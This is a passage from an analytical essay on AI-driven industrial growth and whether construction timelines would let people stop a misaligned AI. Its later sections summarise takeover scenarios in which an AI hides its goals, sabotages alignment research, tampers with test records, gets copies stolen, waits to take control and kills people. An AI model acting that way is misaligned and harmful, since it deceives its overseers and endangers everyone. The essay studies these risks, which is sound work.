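While people still do the physical work, AI could follow it through cameras and microphones and advise each worker. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms through better organisation. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold without any new kind of robot. That seems optimistic. Binder cites figures showing that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50 percent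 more from its inputs than the average plant, and thinks AI could remove only about a third of the difference between good and bad plants. An AI at this stage would still depend on people for physical labour, however large the gain.

Davidson and Hadshar expect that once robots can run factories by themselves, their number will double in about a year at first. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Their forecast rests on two estimates. The first is based on American manufacturers, which produce value each year equal to about half of their physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which good AI management might shorten to one or less. The second is based on a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build their own factories, and hurrying construction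 is expensive, which raises the second estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI planning and design would bring it back to about one.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Going from a million robots to a billion would then take about five years and four months, instead of the ten years it would take at a constant growth rate.

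Smaller machines are faster to build, so in the last stage tiny machines would make most things. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit for robots' doubling time. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. Doubling this fast is much more speculative than the one-year estimate, which is based on existing machines.

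### What could slow the growth

All of these estimates for robots start when a robot can do a worker's job. Lee estimates 10 to 20 years from a fully capable prototype to mass production. That isn't very different from annual doubling, which would turn one million robots into 100 million in about seven years and a billion in ten. The larger disagreement is about how long it will take to develop a robot that can do a worker's job.

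Lee's worry that robots will wear out too quickly matters less when growth is fast, though a robot that broke down every week would still be useless. If the number of robots doubled every year and each lasted three years, factories would have to make only eight robots for every seven they added to the total. If each lasted one year, factories would have to make two for every one they added.

Some tasks may be impossible to automate. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that such "weak links" hold back growth even when machines do nearly everything else. Binder answers that the people whose jobs disappear can do the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned to do those tasks too.

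Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so weak links might not slow an industrial explosion much in its first years. But Binder's answer assumes that people can move into the remaining jobs, and a former accountant can't immediately start installing lithography machines. TSMC couldn't find enough people who could do that in Arizona, even though the country has millions of other workers. Weak links would also keep an AI dependent on people. As long as people do one essential task in twenty, the AI still needs them, even if the economy has become many times larger. Industry could therefore grow explosively before AI became self-sufficient.

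Advanced chips might also be a bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling cutting-edge chip production every year would be difficult with current technology because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that starting more fabs early could make up for the long lead times. But Binder hadn't investigated chips in detail and conceded that the tables might hide the problem by putting chips in a larger category. Binder also assumes that running an AI worker takes roughly as much computation as a human brain, and agrees that growth could be much slower if it took a thousand times as much, though probably not for long.

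Finally, companies take time to adopt new technology. Binder calls a delay of a few years a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable in a forecast of when the explosion will happen, but less reasonable for people who hope to stop a takeover, because they care about how long they have once capable AI exists. If companies took three years to start investing heavily and electricity then took four years to double, people would have seven years instead of four before the first doubling was complete.

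## How far AI can shorten an industrial project

Most of the lead times given so far come from projects run by human engineers and managers. A very capable AI could do much of their work faster, but faster thinking doesn't make concrete harden sooner. The time an AI could save therefore depends on how much of a project's schedule is taken up by thinking and paperwork.

### Thinking and moving matter

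Every phase of a project involves both.

| Phase | Thinking and paperwork | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Comparing sites, writing applications, answering officials' questions | Drilling soil samples, surveying wildlife |
| Design | Drawings, calculations, simulations | Testing materials and prototypes |
| Procurement | Finding suppliers, comparing bids, writing contracts | Making and shipping the machines |
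| Construction | Scheduling crews and deliveries, checking the work | Digging, pouring concrete, fitting pipes |
| Commissioning | Finding faults, choosing settings | Installing machines, running tests, replacing parts |
| Ramp-up in a fab | Analysing yields, choosing the next experiment | Sending wafers through the whole process |

AI could speed up some of the physical work too. A driverless bulldozer can dig all night, and a large team of robots could work on every row of a solar farm at once. Better scheduling would also help, because crews lose time when parts arrive late or when they have to redo work. Taiwanese fab builders already finish in 13 months what takes American builders 24. An AI that chose its experiments well could ramp up a fab in fewer rounds of testing, but it would still have to wait about three months for the results of each round.

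Some delays come from waiting for officials and legal procedures, rather than from thinking or physical work. An AI could write a permit application in a day, but the official who reads it may have a hundred others to get through, and the law may require a public hearing.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only some parts of a job get faster. Suppose a project's phases follow one another, phase *i* normally takes *t*ᵢ months, and AI makes it *s*ᵢ times faster. Then

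new length = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ

and the overall speed-up is the old length divided by the new one.

Suppose a hypothetical project would take 40 months without AI, with 15 months of thinking and paperwork and 25 of physical work. If AI makes the thinking and paperwork 10 times faster and the physical work 1.5 times faster, the project takes 15/10 + 25/1.5 ≈ 18 months, which is 2.2 times as fast. If the physical work doesn't speed up at all, the project takes 1.5 + 25 = 26.5 months, which is 1.5 times as fast.

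Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 25 months of physical work. Going from thinking 10 times faster to thinking infinitely fast saves only a month and a half, whereas doing the physical work 50% faster saves more than eight months. A superintelligent AI would therefore have little advantage over a quick one in paperwork, and its advantage would have to come from better ways of building.

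In real projects, the formula applies only to the phases on the critical path.

### Chip design

Chip design is mostly thinking, and AI has made parts of it much faster. When a company moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its standard cells, the few thousand small circuits from which it builds its chips. According to Nvidia figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and an AI system now does it overnight on one GPU. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says that AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people, and that the main bottleneck is verification, or making sure that the design works.

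OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's first chip, Jalapeño, took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. It says that AI helped the team explore designs and shortened the rounds of measurement and verification. According to Tom's Hardware, designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, at least twice as long. AI doesn't account for all of the difference, though. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip, it also credited the expertise of its partner Broadcom, which saves time by reusing circuitry it has already designed.

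The nine months also cover only part of the project. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out in November 2025. It reports that most of the planned output will come at the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. The project will therefore take about 34 months from initial design to large-scale output, compared with 43 to 49 if the design had taken the usual time. Cutting the design time by half or more shortens the whole project by only 21 to 31 percent. An AI that only wanted more computing power could skip the design and order existing chips, but it would still have to wait for the factory to make them.

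### Licences and permits

AI can also write licence applications quickly. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had turned safety documents for a hypothetical reactor into 208 pages of a licence application in one day. The department says a team typically needs four to six weeks, but it didn't have a team do the same job. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert considered the result about as good as a first draft. The tool sometimes failed to distinguish a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating range, a serious mistake in a safety document.

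*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026) tested an AI tool by having it write one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical small reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Safety analysts estimated that starting from the AI's draft would save about half the usual time, but nobody timed them. The draft gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the test building can hold reactors of at most 20 megawatts, and described emergency cooling systems that the reactor doesn't have. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which was already outdated, so newer models should make fewer such mistakes.

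The estimated saving was much smaller for environmental permits. American agencies have to write an environmental impact statement for many large projects, such as power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI (2026) and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with 19 specialists to test AI agents on 102 tasks that each involved drafting part of a statement. The specialists thought AI could cut drafting time by up to about 15 percent. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) reports that the agents took an average of 8 to 14 minutes per draft. The agents were weakest on accuracy, and even the best one averaged only 3.5 out of 5 for it when other AI models marked the drafts. Since a draft takes minutes but the estimated saving is at most about 15 percent, people probably still spend most of their time checking and correcting the drafts.

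*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports a much larger time saving in medicine. In a test on two applications to begin drug trials, AI tools produced first drafts of the written summaries in 2.6 and 3.7 hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand. These times don't include the work of turning the drafts into something a company could submit.

After a company applies for a reactor licence, it has to answer the regulator's questions. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) models a review with 4,000 questions, about as many as the American reactor company NuScale had to answer. The paper projects that the process would take 42 months without AI, 21 months if each side used AI for its own work, and 15 months if the two sides' AI systems also exchanged questions and answers directly.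 In a small demonstration, AI agents settled two rounds of technical questions in under two minutes, while a formal round usually takes 60 to 90 days.

The model also shows that faster writing would save no time, because the AI finishes its draft long before the physics calculations are done. For the hardest questions, the draft takes six hours, but the calculations take 15 days, a human check at least 7, and formal correspondence another 30. Some questions can't be settled until earlier ones have been, in chains of up to six, so the correspondence alone can take 180 days. Direct exchange between AI systems reduces this to 30. Even if the calculations and the correspondence took no time, the process would still take about a year, with six months of preparation before the application and six months for human experts to check the drafts.

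Real reviews have become faster too, but mainly for reasons other than AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it has cut its schedule estimates for work on existing reactors by roughly 40 percent, and credits a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order. It had planned to spend 27 months reviewing TerraPower's application to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming, but finished in 18. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) says that running reviews in parallel and managing them better has saved up to eight months on some construction permits. A government can therefore get reactors a good deal sooner without AI.

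### Simulation and promises

Simulation can reveal mistakes before construction starts. Engineers often use a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a plant that they update as the plant changes. Sinha Roy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that digital twins reduce schedule delays by about 20 percent. The total project time falls by a smaller percentage. If a 40-month project would otherwise finish 10 months late, cutting the delay by 20 percent saves 2 of the 50 months, or 4 percent.

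Companies promise far more than this. Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia aim to halve the time needed to develop a reactor, using AI for everything from design to operation. OpenAI expects the average approval time for projects under federal review to fall from months to weeks, but its own test supports a time saving of up to 15 percent on one part of the paperwork. Better models could make both goals achievable, but neither has been met so far.

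### Colossus in 122 days

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, had started up Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying the work took 122 days "from start to finish". According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, builders had told Musk to expect 18 to 24 months, so xAI was about five times as fast as they had estimated. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI then doubled the number of chips in about 92 more days.

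Much of what xAI needed was already there. The appliance maker Electrolux had opened a factory on the site in 2012 and closed it in 2020. *The Factory That Changed Everything* describes 785,000 square feet of industrial space, with floors strong enough for racks of servers. The factory also came with 15 megawatts of power, enough to run 7,500 of the 100,000 chips by the earlier estimate of two kilowatts per chip. The 122 days don't include the time spent building the factory or making the chips.

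xAI brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply the rest of the power. Aerial photographs from May 2025 showed 35 of them running at the site, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility* reports that the county granted a permit for 15 turbines that July, after months of argument with environmental groups. Colossus had been operating for ten months by then.

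When people in Memphis objected to more turbines, xAI bought an old power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators gave it temporary permission to run turbines. That plant supplies a second data centre, Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis says xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

AI couldn't manage a project like Colossus in 2024, so the speed came from money and management. The company used an empty factory, worked with two large server makers, and didn't wait for the slow grid connection. A misaligned AI with a rich and impatient backer could build just as quickly, even if it were no better than people at construction. But Colossus doesn't show that anyone could build a fab in 122 days, because a data centre consists largely of finished equipment that workers connect, while in a fab, engineers have to get hundreds of manufacturing steps to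 work together after the machines arrive.

### What superintelligence might add

Todd guesses that, with help from superintelligence, robot production could grow 2 to 10 times faster than would have been possible in the past. AI would manage the construction of the factories, and the first robots would work around the clock to build more of them.

*AI 2027* predicts a speed-up within this range. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Ford's Willow Run plant took three years to reach a bomber an hour, and the scenario assumes that superintelligent AI could manage a similar conversion in one. It also predicts that investors will supply the money and that governments will help for fear of falling behind China. The AI companies could buy car makers to get their factories, and could build new factories in special economic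 zones without the usual regulations. Alexander is sceptical that it could happen so fast, but says he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his co-authors' research.

Amdahl's law can show what these forecasts require. The table uses the invented 40-month project and again assumes that AI makes the thinking 10 times faster.

| Forecast | Project length | How much faster the physical work must be |
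|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster (Todd's low figure) | 20 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 times faster (*AI 2027*) | 13 months | 2.1 times |
| 10 times faster (Todd's high figure) | 4 months | 10 times |

Taiwanese fab builders are already 1.8 times as fast as American ones, so the low figure looks realistic and the *AI 2027* figure is not far beyond what people have done. The high figure would require new construction methods or an enormous number of robots. Forethought estimates that superhuman AI control of today's factories could cut the time they need to double by a factor of two to four. It warns that finishing new factories in weeks instead of one to two years, about a fiftyfold speed-up, would be very expensive and probably require much better technology.

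The history of Willow Run partly supports the one-year estimate, since much of the three years went into correcting drawings and adapting to design changes, which a capable AI could do quickly. But Ford already had government backing and almost unlimited money, so an AI with the same advantages would have to save two of the three years through better engineering and faster physical work.

### A shorter project and an unchanged response

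If people respond no faster than before, every month that AI cuts from a project also reduces their margin for stopping it. Suppose they need 24 months to notice a project, understand the danger, decide what to do and carry it out. A 40-month project leaves them a margin of 16 months. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the project takes 26.5 months and the margin falls to 2.5 months. Shortening the project by a third therefore reduces the margin by 84 percent. If the physical work also becomes 1.5 times faster, the project finishes about six months before people can stop it.

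The same calculation applies to the fastest fab described earlier, which a determined government could bring to full output in about 31 months with Taiwanese builders. Permits and design would take 6 of those months, construction 13 and the ramp-up 12. If AI made permits and design 10 times faster and the other two phases 1.5 times faster, the fab would take about 17 months. The ramp-up would last only eight months, enough for two full rounds of wafers and most of a third, so the AI would have to get most of the settings right from the start.

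Faster paperwork also gives people less time to stop a project before construction begins, when stopping it is easiest. Outsiders often learn about a project from its permit application.

Institutions can speed up approvals, as the NRC has done for reactors, but they may take much longer to stop or limit a project that is already running. xAI built Colossus in Memphis in four months. The county didn't decide about the turbines until ten months after Colossus opened, and then it allowed 15 of them.

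## The reply that people would build it themselves

xAI built Colossus because it wanted more computing power, and no AI had to trick it into doing so. According to the economic reply, people will build the rest of what a misaligned AI needs for similar reasons, so the AI can do its job well and wait until it no longer needs them. Whether the reply holds depends on how strong profit and rivalry are as motives, and on whether a misaligned AI could afford to wait.

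### Profit

Carl Shulman told Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars could do work that now pays skilled people $100 an hour. A $30,000 chip would pay for itself in under two weeks of continuous work, ignoring the cost of electricity. A factory robot would pay for itself within months, which is similar to Forethought's estimate.

Building quickly costs more. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years, but if industry is to double in one year, the factory has to earn back most of its cost in that year. Shulman therefore multiplies capital costs by ten. He expects mass production and automation to cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to perhaps $5,000, so the tenfold increase would only bring it back to $50,000.

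These figures assume today's wages. As robots became common, the price of their work would fall and later investors would earn less. But early investors would earn so much that they wouldn't need an AI to persuade them. The profit argument is weaker for the last few jobs still done by people, which Lee doubts are worth automating.

### Fear of falling behind

People often block profitable construction. In New York and San Francisco, building restrictions push housing prices to several times the cost of construction. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#191*, Shulman says he doesn't expect such restrictions to stop automated industry, because one permissive country would be enough to start it. If the United States refused, the United Arab Emirates could allow the construction and multiply its income a hundredfold, and voters elsewhere would see what they were missing.

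Nuclear power seems to be a counterexample, because regulation made it uncompetitive in most countries even though it is safer than fossil fuels. Shulman sees two differences between it and automated industry. First, France built many reactors but couldn't supply the whole world with cheap electricity, whereas automated industry could spread from one country to its trading partners and eventually into the oceans and space. Second, no country risked losing the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. He thinks nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had them.

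To illustrate the stakes, Scott Alexander supposes in Astral Codex Ten that full automation would make an economy grow by 50 percent a year and half-hearted automation by 25 percent. If two countries started with economies of equal size, the fully automated one would be 2.5 times as large as the other after five years.

Governments could still agree to go more slowly. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, suggested that people whose incomes had just risen tenfold would have more to lose and would want a safer pace. Shulman has some hope of this. Even someone who strongly favours growth might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. But each government could also cite safety as a reason to keep up, since falling behind a rival is frightening. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that leaders would badly want a deal but would suspect the other side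 of running a secret data centre. So fear of rivals gives governments a strong reason to build until they can check that others are keeping to an agreement.

Shulman also points out that an AI takeover isn't in any state's interest. If governments understood the danger well, they would insist on safe systems before they built anything. The economic reply assumes that they won't understand the danger well enough, or trust each other enough, in time to do so.

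### Why a misaligned AI could wait

Alexander expects aligned and misaligned superintelligences to ask for the same things. Both would want to automate the economy quickly, the aligned one to cure cancer and make everyone rich, and the misaligned one to have its own industry and be able to kill people without losing its electricity supply. Both would start with technologies that speed up later automation, such as humanoid robots and automated laboratories. An aligned AI might advise keeping human operators and off switches that a misaligned one would rather remove, but a company in a hurry might want to remove them too.

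People couldn't tell from an AI's good behaviour whether it was loyal. Shulman borrows Holden Karnofsky's comparison to King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him most, only for them to treat him badly once he can't take it back. During training, people can alter or delete an AI that misbehaves, so an AI with hidden goals has a reason to behave just as well as a loyal one.

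Such an AI would also have good reasons to stay with the company that made it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains them in an interview on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The leading companies control most AI chips, so an escaped AI would have little computing power and would soon fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. People might also notice the escape and unite against the AI. An AI that stayed could come to make most of the company's decisions, and later advise the government.

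Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would lose very little by waiting. A few galaxies move out of its reach every year, a tiny fraction of what it could still have, though some people argue that this loss would make it hurry. A solar flare or an asteroid might do damage in the meantime, but the biggest risk would be that people decided to take back control.

An AI that can't pass its goals on to the next model will lose if it waits, because its makers will replace it. Lifland considers this the strongest case for trying to escape. The economic reply therefore works best for an AI that can influence its successors.

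### AI 2027

The fullest description of this kind of takeover is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is a few months behind. The takeover happens in one of the scenario's two endings, the one Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought more likely.

| Date | What happens |
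|---|---|
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a memo about signs that OpenBrain's AI is misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. |
| November 2027 | The AI designs a successor that serves its own goals. China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the American president refuses. |
| December 2027 | This is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. |
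| 2028 | America and China set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and AI plans the construction. |
| End of 2028 | The zones are producing a million robots a month. |
| 2029 | The two countries replace their AIs with a joint successor, which is also misaligned. Zones spread around the world. |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. |

Construction continues openly for about two years without effective resistance. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI earn high salaries building the factories. The AI tells American generals that China is developing terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. In *AI 2027*'s own summary, the AI finds it easy to get people to deploy it widely because that is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". People trust the AI more with each week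 that passes without a betrayal, and they mock those who predicted disaster.

In this scenario, people lose control before construction starts, so the time it takes gives them no chance to stop the AI. If fabs took ten years longer to build, people might live ten years longer, but they still wouldn't be in control.

However, people could still physically stop the AI at this point. In December 2027 it decides against an open coup because they could probably still unplug it. They don't try because the officials who could order it talk to the AI for hours every day and see no reason to shut it down. The date is therefore a forecast about politics, which better data on construction times couldn't confirm or refute.

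The story also contains a clear warning from OpenBrain's own researchers, which has nothing to do with factories. If two committee members had changed their votes, a majority would have favored stopping. The other ending begins with the decision to stop, and people keep control of the AI. But Lifland says even this ending requires some luck, because they have only a few months to make their AI safe.

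Lifland also admits that little thought went into why the AI waits until 2030. While it waits, the AI is certain that people won't take back control but not yet certain that its industry can run without them, which he calls "a bit of a weird combination". A different AI might strike earlier or never. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 percent, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

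*AI 2027* is a scenario, and the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote it, chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year. Their median forecasts were somewhat later and have since moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches the best human experts went from 2028 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group estimated that real progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. It also noted that China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens in the scenario by mid-2026.

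These forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. So they are not evidence against the window argument, which is about whether people would slow it down.

### Losing control before the takeover

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the important date is the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before AI openly rules anyone.

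He gave three examples. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors are about to release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. In another, AI-driven persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. In the third, which is closest to the economic reply, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them down is too strong.

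If that happened, people would get no warning from the construction, and they would become less able to stop it as the danger grew, because every new factory would add owners, workers and tax revenue that depended on it continuing. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose this ability gradually and might already have begun to lose it. His examples describe what could happen but don't show how likely it is. A profitable industry can also lose a political fight, especially while it is small.

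### Vetoes, ownership and maintenance

People might keep some control by approving large projects, owning the factories and doing part of the maintenance. But a veto protects people only if somebody is willing to use it against an AI whose advice has usually been right. In *AI 2027*, people formally keep much of this control. Leaders still approve the AI's major decisions, but its advice is so good that officials almost always take it. Early investors in the zones become trillionaires and have no wish to stop something that is making them rich.

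Maintenance work protects people better than construction work does, for as long as the AI depends on it. But it gives people control only if they are willing to stop working, and the well-paid builders in the story have little reason to stop.

Lifland's interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave another reason AIs might respect human property, which he credited to an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. Many AIs with different goals would need something like property rights to trade. An AI that helped to seize human property would set a precedent that more capable AIs might later use against it. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so an AI could eventually stop worrying about more capable successors. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take a very long time. The argument is strongest if progress is slow and no single AI gets far ahead, which is the opposite of what happens in *AI 2027*.

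### Staying hidden for years

A patient AI has to avoid exposure for as long as it waits. If people have a 20 percent chance each year of finding convincing evidence against it, it has a 51 percent chance of staying hidden for three years and an 11 percent chance for ten. Lifland's median estimate of the time between fully automated coding and superintelligence is two years, but he thinks there is roughly a one in five chance that it will take ten years or more. If progress is that slow, early misaligned systems will have to hide for a long time before they are capable enough to take control of the tests. Once they control the tests, the yearly risk of exposure could fall close to zero.

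The AI also has to pass on its goals whenever its makers replace it. Filan asked why an AI should succeed at this when people find it so hard to give AIs the goals they want. Lifland answered that the AI in the story puts perhaps a thousand times as much effective thought into the problem as people could. He was unsure, but thought copying existing goals might also be easier than instilling new ones.

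Waiting would also give researchers time to find better ways of aligning AI and testing its goals. How much this helps depends on who does the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain relies on the misaligned AI itself, which holds back the small part of the work that might expose it. But OpenBrain's researchers notice that the AI does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. So even in this scenario, the AI can't just do its job and wait, because it has to sabotage some of the research and doing so leaves evidence.

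### Rival AIs

Competing companies might expose each other's misaligned AIs. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, changes *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. After the memo leaks, the president orders OpenBrain's AI and a competitor's AI to test each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week. The results are ambiguous because OpenBrain's AI has already tampered with its records, but officials conclude that the AI is more likely than not misaligned and shut it down.

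By then the AI has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy has formed an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The AI later spreads more copies across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. Competition therefore exposes the AI but also gives it an ally and places to go. The story also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government reacts somewhat more competently than in *AI 2027*, so competition may not be the only reason the AI is exposed.

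Lifland is unsure whether several misaligned AIs would cooperate, since that depends on how similar their goals are. He also thinks a small lead could grow into a large one. A company with better AI can get more out of each chip, so it can afford to outbid its competitors for chips. Rival AIs are most useful to people if at least one of them is aligned and people can tell which one to believe.

### Opposition to the boom itself

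People may oppose a factory even if they don't suspect the AI of anything, because they dislike the pollution, fear for their jobs or think that one company is becoming too powerful. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo turns existing distrust of AI into a massive backlash, and many members of Congress want to stop AI because of job losses. In Veld's scenario, an AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The company withdraws the AI, and Congress passes a law that makes AI companies submit their models for government testing.

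This is a gap in the economic reply, because even if construction reveals nothing about an AI's goals, people might slow it down for other reasons and gain time by accident. Shulman answers that builders would move somewhere more welcoming, as xAI did with its extra turbines. All the major powers would have to cooperate to stop builders from moving between countries.

The public reaction has so far been weaker than *AI 2027* predicted. Its largest error has been its forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey its forecasters chose shows no increase, although they think people pay much more attention to AI than a year ago.

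### What construction would tell people

Construction gives some warning, although the strong version of the economic reply denies this. It shows how quickly AI is becoming able to do without people, whatever the AI's goals are. A government could decide in advance how much independence it would tolerate and halt construction at that point, without having to prove that an AI was hostile.

Despite the objections, a weaker version of the reply holds, which is that construction gives no special warning of a takeover. A leaked memo, a rival's tests or a fatal accident can reveal something about an AI's goals, but one more robot factory looks like a good investment whether the AI is loyal or not. So the years of construction help only if people learn about the danger in some other way, or have set a limit beforehand, and are still willing to act.

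## What the investment boom of 2024 to 2026 has built

According to the economic reply, people will build what a misaligned AI needs because doing so is profitable. The spending on AI infrastructure since 2024 is the first large test of that claim. Companies have bought chips, data centres and power about as eagerly as we would expect if the claim were true, but they have bought few of the robots and little of the supporting industry that an AI would need to operate without people.

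### Spending by the largest companies

Much of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Quartz (2026) puts their combined capital spending (on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets) at $224 billion in 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much. The 2025 figures below come from the April edition of *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026), and the 2024 figures for Alphabet and Meta come from *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*.

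| Company | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026 | Plan for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | $134.7 billion | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | $91.5 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | – | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $224 billion | $416.4 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

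The totals are approximate, because each company defines capital spending in its own way. Microsoft includes new finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases, while Alphabet counts only cash payments, according to Epoch AI. Using the same measure for these four companies and Oracle, Epoch AI found from their official filings that their spending grew by 72 percent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. The plans for 2026 would continue that trend. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts all American business investment in buildings, machinery and software at $4.3 trillion a year. The four companies' plans come to about a sixth of that, though they spend some of the money abroad.

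Chips and other computing equipment take the largest share of the spending. Alphabet says that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres the other 35 percent. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's spending in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Neither company gives a separate figure for power. Part of the cost of power doesn't appear in capital spending, because companies buy electricity under long contracts that count as running costs (财联社, *美股财报季后的思考*, 2026).

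### A small effect on American output

This spending has raised American GDP surprisingly little. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, that investment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman ran the extra spending through the Federal Reserve's large economic model and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

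Imports account for almost all of the difference. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending buys foreign goods, including close to 90 percent of the spending on computers but only about 10 percent of the spending on construction. About one percentage point of the 1.3 therefore paid for production in other countries, which doesn't count towards American GDP. The boom has also pushed up share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend. With that included, he estimates that GDP is about 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. Furman warns that this estimate comes from a single model, and it leaves out any productivity gains. He thinks these are small so far, as do Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*.

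GDP alone would not have revealed one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, which supports Kokotajlo's argument that GDP is a poor guide to how close a takeover might be. The imports also show how much of the industry is outside the United States. An AI in an American data centre still depends on chip factories in Taiwan and memory factories in South Korea, so a government that controlled only the data centres wouldn't control the factories needed to replace their hardware.

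Slowing the boom would be less politically risky than the size of the spending suggests. According to Furman's model, if data-centre construction fell back and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is far from a recession. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from economists at the University of Hawaiʻi. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, AI earns so much money that nobody can muster the political support to slow it down. The American economy hasn't reached that point. Shareholders would still object strongly, because seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out.

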